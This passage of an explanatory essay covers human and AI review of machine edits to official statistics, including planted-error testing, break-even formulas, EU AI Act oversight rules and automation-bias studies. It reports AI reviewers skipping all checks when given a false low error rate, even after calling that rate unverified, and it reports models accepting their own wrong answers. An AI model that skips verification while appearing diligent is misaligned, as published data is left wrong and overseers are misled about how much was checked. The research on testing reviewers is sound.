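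The estimate can be far too low even when reviewers work separately. In one comparison from *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two AI models reviewed documents and code containing 150 planted errors. One found 56, the other found 64, and 35 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 102. The models found 85 different errors between them, so the formula would put the number they missed at about 17, but they missed 65.

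### When review makes the data worse

The formula used earlier for Swedish and American coders applies to any review. With e for the machine's error rate, d for the detection rate and o for the overcorrection rate, it becomes

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o.

The table uses a detection rate of 50% and an overcorrection rate of 1%.

| Machine's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
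|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.50% | 0.95% | 3.45% |
| 2% | 1.00% | 0.98% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.49% |

Review improves the data only if it removes more errors than it adds, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)o. Rearranging gives a break-even point of

e = o / (o + d) = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 2%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch. This assumption is often wrong for machine edits, because reverting a wrong edit restores the old value, which may be wrong too. If a firm reports 340,000 instead of 340 and a program changes it to 34, the revert button restores 340,000. If only 80% of caught errors end up with the right value, the effective detection rate is 40% and the break-even point rises to about 2.4%.

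It also assumes that every overcorrection leaves a wrong value, that all errors do equal harm, and that d and o stay the same when the machine improves. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled edit, the break-even point falls to 0.2%. An office could therefore reasonably keep reviewing notes on coverage while accepting comma changes without review.

To measure overcorrection, the office needs edits that experts have confirmed are right, rather than planted errors. If a reviewer rejects 6 of 600 confirmed edits, the overcorrection rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.2%. With a detection rate of 50%, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. I would want a larger test before switching off a review.

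### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors can be too easy to find. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) tested AI models on the accounts of 43 large American companies, creating each error by changing one figure by a set percentage. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors when the planted figures were left unrounded, but only 79% after Panda rounded them like the others.

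Tests on software show a larger gap, partly because of how the researchers measured it. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five models look for bugs in code changes. The best model's F1 score was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the real changes were much longer, with a median of 117 lines instead of 5, and the researchers counted every line that developers later altered as the location of a bug. On 50 other real changes, for which people had selected the reference comments, the same model scored 0.364. Planted bugs still inflated the model's score, but probably by a factor of two or three rather than the thirteen that the first comparison suggests.

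The best source of realistic errors is probably an office's own history of wrong edits that someone caught later. That history leaves out the errors nobody noticed, so experts should add some subtle ones, such as a figure that breaks a definition. Language models can also generate errors. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) describes training them to pick a cell in a table and introduce an error.

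The office should also plant the errors in its own data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, gave AI models public tables with known errors, first with the real names and then with invented ones. In the film table, some rows had a range of years where a single year belonged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of these for real films but only 18% when the titles and people were fictitious, even though the ranges were the same. A model that does well on famous companies may likewise do badly on a small firm absent from its training data.

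A model's knowledge of the subject can also cause it to overcorrect. Yang and colleagues assigned new directors to well-known films and told the models to rely on the table. Some commercial models left the names unchanged, but others changed up to 40% of them back to the real directors. A statistical office could have this problem when its file deliberately differs from common knowledge, for instance by keeping an institution's former name for an older period.

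Experts should check the answer key as well. Yang and colleagues found that a spreadsheet had garbled some of the supposedly correct values in a table of medical articles. One repair matched the official record but received no credit.

### Rare errors and attention

Planting errors makes them more common in the edits a reviewer checks. If 20 of 1,000 edits are wrong and the office plants 40 more errors, the share rises from 2% to nearly 6%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to drifting attention, based on a test of 60 people. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors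 during a test may therefore catch a smaller share in a file without planted errors.

However, planting errors regularly might keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and pointing out the T afterwards, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed rare.

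The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Planting only swapped digits therefore probably won't make an office's reviewers better at spotting wrong definitions.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment also increased false alarms. More false alarms would matter with a good model, because doubling the overcorrection rate from 1% to 2% raises the break-even point from about 2% to almost 4%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. All of these experiments used letters or images, so their relevance to a statistician reading notes is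 uncertain.

### Keeping planted errors out of published data

Airports have a good solution to this problem. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, not to the bag itself. When the screener spots the weapon, the system immediately reveals that the image was planted.

An office can plant errors only in the copy that the reviewer sees and keep a separate list of each planted item's key, true value and planted value. After the review, a program discards the reviewer's decisions on those items and takes their values from the original file. Just before loading, the program compares every item on the list with its true value and blocks the file if any differ.

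Changes that a reviewer makes because of a planted error are harder to remove than the error itself. Suppose the office changes a firm's turnover from 340 to 430, and the reviewer accepts the figure and raises the industry total by 90 to match. Restoring the 340 would leave the total 90 too high, so someone has to recheck everything the reviewer changed in the same record or in any total that includes it. Planting errors in a copy of a file from last year avoids this risk, but reviewers may recognise the file and read it more carefully than usual.

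The audit record should label planted errors too. Otherwise, a later model may learn from them as if they were real edits.

### An AI reviewer that decides how much to check

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) used planted errors to test an AI model that reviews another AI model's drafts. The experiment had no human participants, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people.

Lijo starts with a mathematical model of checking. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find. Let c be the cost of a missed error and r the cost of repairing one, both in minutes. The best time to spend checking is then

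V = k × ln(e / e₀), where e₀ = k / (c − r),

and if the error rate e is below e₀, it is best not to check at all. With k = 5, c = 600 and r = 10, e₀ is about 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and about 4 minutes at 2%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error afterwards. According to this theory, a better drafter saves checking time but doesn't improve the final result until its error rate falls below e₀.

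In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the second quarter of 2026. Each draft had at most one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period, another company's figure or swapped digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking everything therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600).

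Lijo fixed the hypotheses after a pilot and before the main run of 540 sessions.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More lookups catch more errors, with diminishing returns | 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% |
| The reviewer checks more when told a higher error rate | Yes, but 96% of reviews made either no lookups or all nine |
| Where it checks, the share of drafts with a missed error doesn't depend on the error rate | No missed errors at rates of 10% or more |
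| If told too low an error rate, it checks less | 7.2 fewer lookups per draft |
| It then misses more errors | 22.5% of briefs kept a wrong figure, compared with none |
| It misses more than the reduced checking explains | No |

The evidence for diminishing returns is weak. Each lookup from the second to the ninth added about 8 percentage points.

The results on false information are stronger. In 40 drafts, the true error rate was 30%, but the AI reviewer's instructions gave it as 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Using the times the instructions assigned to checks and missed errors, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. In another set of 40 reviews, the instructions also warned the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified, but 17.5% of the drafts still kept a wrong figure. In 26 of these reviews, the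 reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the errors it missed were in reviews without such a lookup. An office with an AI reviewer could therefore require a lookup for every figure and have the software log each one, instead of letting the model decide what to look up. The study covers only one reviewer model, which was following the prices in its instructions, and other models may behave differently.

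The reviews were also unnecessary for the drafts without planted errors, because Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote them, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method left an error.

Lijo uses a rule to decide when an office can skip review. If n carefully checked items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 140 briefs, that limit is 2.1%. To show that the error rate of a model's edits is below the 2% break-even point calculated earlier, an office would need to check about 150 edits and find no errors.

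### False alarms and false assurances

Many AI reviewers catch errors by flagging nearly everything. In Panda's test, nine of fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the 43 correct statements, and seven of those flagged all of them. A reviewer that flags everything catches every error but saves the statisticians no work, because they still have to check the whole file. A program with fixed accounting rules caught 52% of the errors and raised no false alarms.

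The models usually did the arithmetic correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other current assets. The instructions included a checklist of such sums, which probably encouraged the mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make models reject more correct code.

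A reviewer that raises few false alarms may still miss most errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems detected about a third. An office that rated a reviewer only by its comments would not notice the defects it missed. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also struggled with errors planted in financial documents, but the models it names, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, are much weaker than current ones.

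AI reviewers can also trust another program's report too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check existed lowered the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Testing each note against the code first, in a separate request, recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

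A label such as "grammar only" beside an edit is the same kind of assurance. In the credit-union note, that label could lead an AI reviewer to approve the change from "before" to "from". The safest approach is to withhold the first model's explanation until the reviewer has compared the two versions.

### Reviewers from the same model family

Models are poor at detecting their own mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models answer questions and check answers. They defined the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If 88% of accepted answers are right and 80% of all answers are, the gain is 8 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model from its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different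 family. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. Notes on what a series covers are closer to factual recall.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in six small models that answered questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Even when a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

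Reviewers from different developers share fewer errors, but estimates of how many vary. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared only 16% to 21% of their errors when checking other systems' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were strongly correlated, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2025 study mainly measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the 2026 figures measure how often they are wrong on the same item.

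Kumar and colleagues conclude that adding a second model doesn't help, but their figures look unreliable. They report that the best model found 29% of bugs alone and at most 23% when they combined its findings with another model's, even though a combined list can't contain fewer bugs than either original list.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* is more useful for descriptive text. On documents, all six setups with a reviewer from another developer scored higher than all four in which the model reviewed its own text. On code, the model that had written it did best. Reviewers from other developers also sometimes flagged real features or tools as non-existent. An AI reviewer could reject the name of a newly founded institution in the same way. The study can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a better one, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well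 as a mixed pair.

Jin and colleagues had some success with a narrower check. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they turned the difference into a specific question about the image and asked the model that question without showing it either answer. For the credit-union note, the question might be whether the central bank's data for 2014 include credit unions. In their trial, this check withdrew approval from 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also from 12% of the right ones. If every withdrawn right answer counts as a new error, the break-even formula gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), so the check helps only when more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. If items with withdrawn approval go to a statistician instead, each takes a few minutes to read.

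## Who answers for an edit: rules and their critics

However an office combines AI reviewers, automatic checks and statisticians, somebody has to answer for what it publishes. Official texts and legal scholars discuss who that should be, and a few experiments have tested whether holding people accountable makes them check more carefully.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a thesis on people who work with automation, distinguishes responsibility from accountability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is an obligation, while accountability means being prepared to explain what one did. A statistician whose job is to check the credit-union note is responsible for it. They are also accountable if someone may later ask why they let the model change "before 2015" to "from 2015".

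To answer properly for an edit, the statistician needs the authority to refuse it, or the whole file, even if that delays publication. They also need the central bank's description, enough time to read it, and a record of what they saw and decided, since they are unlikely to remember one note among hundreds. A statistician who had one minute and no source can only say that the sentence read well, and whoever designed the job has to explain why the edit wasn't checked against the source.

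### What the official texts require

The UN's ten principles for official statistics are the most general of these texts. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, they guide the production of both data and metadata and reinforce accountability. The second principle calls for statistical agencies to choose their processing methods on strictly professional grounds, and the third calls for them to publish information on sources, methods and procedures. None of the ten requires a person to approve each edit, so an office that lets software correct commas without review can comply, provided it has professional reasons and tells users.

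UNECE has written a framework for AI in official statistics. According to the Living Library, a website that collects publications on governance, the framework's principles include fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, and it also provides guidelines and examples. It is practical guidance rather than law. *AI and quality in official statistics* (2025), which draws on work at Britain's Office for National Statistics, describes the lack of agreed ways to evaluate language models' output as a significant challenge. An office that promises "human review" therefore has to decide for itself what the review should achieve.

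Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision.

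Editing statistical data is very probably not a high-risk use, however. Most high-risk uses are listed in the Act's Annex III, which has no entry for producing statistics. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. A system's purpose matters more than the subject of its data, and a model that codes job titles for a table of occupations doesn't decide who gets a job. The classification could change if an authority used the same coded records to decide individual benefit claims, but the UN principles already rule that out by allowing agencies to use individual data only for statistics.

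The rules on human oversight don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before most were due to start in August 2026.

| High-risk system | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Product, or safety component of a product, under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities, without significant design changes | 2 August 2030 |

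One duty, in Article 4, does apply to ordinary editing tools, because it covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but the 2026 regulation softened this to taking measures to support that knowledge. For a statistical office in the EU, training reviewers is therefore closer to a legal requirement than having them review edits.

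### When someone finds the error after release

Correction policies show who decides what to do once a wrong edit has reached the public. At Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), statisticians judge whether revising published data is in the public interest. If necessary, the chief statistician asks the National Statistician's office for advice. HSE corrects small errors in the next scheduled release and annotates the tables. If an error is substantial, HSE acts immediately, notifies users through its website and e-bulletin, and identifies key users who need to know. It also marks the web page if correcting a significant error is likely to take more than a week.

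Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, applies a different test in its *Corrections and revisions policy for official statistics*, updated on 17 December 2025. Ofqual assesses how far an error could affect how readers interpret a publication, and republishes the release if there is such a risk. A correction notice then explains the cause, the remedy, the extent of the impact and the sections affected. The policy doesn't specify which person makes the assessment.

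Ofqual's test suits metadata better than one based on the size of the numerical change. An office that judged errors by size might leave the false credit-union note until the next release. Under Ofqual's test, the note is a reason to republish because it misleads readers about the data.

Neither policy mentions the person who approved the faulty item. The institution answers to users, which seems right, since users can't judge an individual reviewer's work. Explaining the cause is harder. Calling it "human error" would mislead if a model wrote the sentence and the review tool showed no source. An office can give a better explanation only if its audit record includes the model, its instructions and whether the reviewer opened the source.

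### The case against relying on a reviewer

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the checks they expect. The policies also do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person reviews it. This creates a "false sense of security" and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the results. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes a more mundane explanation for failed oversight, that overseers have tight schedules and many cases.

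In Madeleine Clare Elish's account, the human nearest a failure can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person, who had little control, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

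A statistician who has a diff but no source also has an incomplete view. If the credit-union error comes to light, the log will show "J. Smith, accepted". The people who chose the model, wrote vague instructions or set the daily quota are harder to find in it.

Green proposes moving the main duty from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the use and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

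Statistical offices can supply this evidence more easily than most agencies because they can plant errors in the data to test their reviewers. A court can't add invented defendants to its caseload to test a judge. Democratic approval is harder to reconcile with official statistics. The UN principles have agencies choose methods on professional grounds, partly to keep politicians from influencing the figures, and a political vote on editing methods would weaken that protection. An office could instead publish its test results and consult users, but still make the decision itself.

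The force of Green's objection depends on what the office would do without the reviewer. If it would load the edits anyway, even a weak review can improve the data, as long as overcorrection is rare. But if the office lets a model rewrite its notes only because a reviewer is supposed to check the edits, the reviewer has to catch a large enough share of the errors to justify that decision.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes keeping human overseers but designing institutions on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials they can't fully trust. The principles include requiring reasons for decisions, limiting how long a mandate lasts, and having several people decide. An office that edits data could apply them by rotating reviewers between series and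 independently verifying a sample of edits. Laux's proposal is theoretical and untested, but it has an advantage over Green's because an office can introduce it one piece at a time, without waiting for public approval.

### Does accountability make people check?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, along with the task and the interface. Much of the evidence comes from flight simulations that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began in the 1990s.

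Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how large the problem was before attempts to reduce it. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

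| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance but made students miss far more of the events it overlooked. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. An office therefore can't assume that reviewers who know a model makes mistakes will look for them.

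Researchers then tested whether accountability reduced automation bias. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of participants and reported benefits among people who felt accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that telling some of them they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This correlation is weaker evidence, because careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

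Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" signals that had never appeared but would have fitted the automation's message. A reviewer explaining an approval weeks later may likewise remember opening a source they never opened, so it is safer for the software to log which sources reviewers open.

Imposed accountability did work with students. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 students use a decision aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students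 the researchers held accountable.

A more recent test, closer to office work, had a different result. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to use an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening the detailed pages. One group received basic instructions. Another also read a warning that such systems make errors and that checking was essential. The third read that data-protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

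The warning led people to check more, but the message about responsibility did not. Yet the third group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 in the basic group. Their logged clicks, page visits and time showed no matching increase, which is a good reason to distrust a box labelled "I have checked this edit". People who used the detailed pages more tended to choose a larger number of suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.49.

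The studies differ too much to show why accountability worked in some and not in others. Wilkins cites a 1999 review which found that accountability usually helps most when people don't know their audience's views and learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves. Kupfer's third group did learn this beforehand, so timing alone isn't enough. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. The two groups differed in some of the ways they played with the partner, but the results were inconclusive.

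Requiring a second person to sign off doesn't seem to reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier flight simulation in which crews of two were as prone to it as people working alone. Participants did better if the researchers had explained automation bias to them and encouraged them to verify, while a prompt to verify helped less on its own.

### Signing off 500 edits in a day

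Suppose a statistician has to approve 500 edits in a working day of 450 minutes, not counting breaks. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple condition for real review:

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items, L the time that a proper check of one item takes, and C the reviewer's available time. Naito presents this as a hypothesis and hasn't measured it in any institution, but it is useful as bookkeeping. The times below are invented, with five minutes for an edit that requires opening the source.

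| Plan | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Check all 500 edits against their sources | 500 × 5 = 2,500 minutes |
| Give every edit the same time and open no sources | 500 × 0.9 = 450 minutes |
| Compare 440 minor edits with the old wording for 15 seconds each, and check 60 important ones against their sources | 110 + 300 = 410 minutes |

The 54 seconds per edit in the second plan is more than enough to check a comma but far too little to check a note on coverage. Cutting review time also tends to make people lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, which were of lower average validity.

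Naito worries most that the load will keep growing, because anyone can submit a patent application or a scientific paper. A statistical office has more control, since it decides how many edits to request from its model. It can have a program approve the purely cosmetic edits, and it can postpone others or tell the model to change less.

The third plan leaves 40 minutes, enough for a colleague to ask about ten of the previous day's decisions at four minutes each. The statistician should know that these conversations will happen but not which edits they will cover. The questions should concern accuracy, not the number of edits finished. The experiments give some reason to expect this to help, but an office should test it with planted errors. The office could also start the day with a specific warning, such as "last month this model got the date wrong in 3% of the notes it rewrote", which is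 probably more useful than a reminder of the statistician's duties.

The sign-off should describe what the statistician did. A single signature under 500 edits implies that all 500 were checked in the same way. Two entries would be more accurate, one for the 440 edits compared only with the old wording and one for the 60 compared with a source. The statistician also needs the power to stop the file from going forward. If the first 30 important edits include five wrong dates, sending the whole file back is more sensible than correcting those five notes and continuing.

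If 2% of a day's 500 edits are wrong and the statistician catches 40% of those, six wrong edits enter the database each day, or about 1,300 in a year of 220 working days. When a user finds one of these errors, it makes little sense to blame only the statistician, who worked as carefully as the day allowed. Checking all 500 edits against their sources would take five and a half days. A manager who allows one day has decided that most edits will go in without that check, and should sign for that decision.
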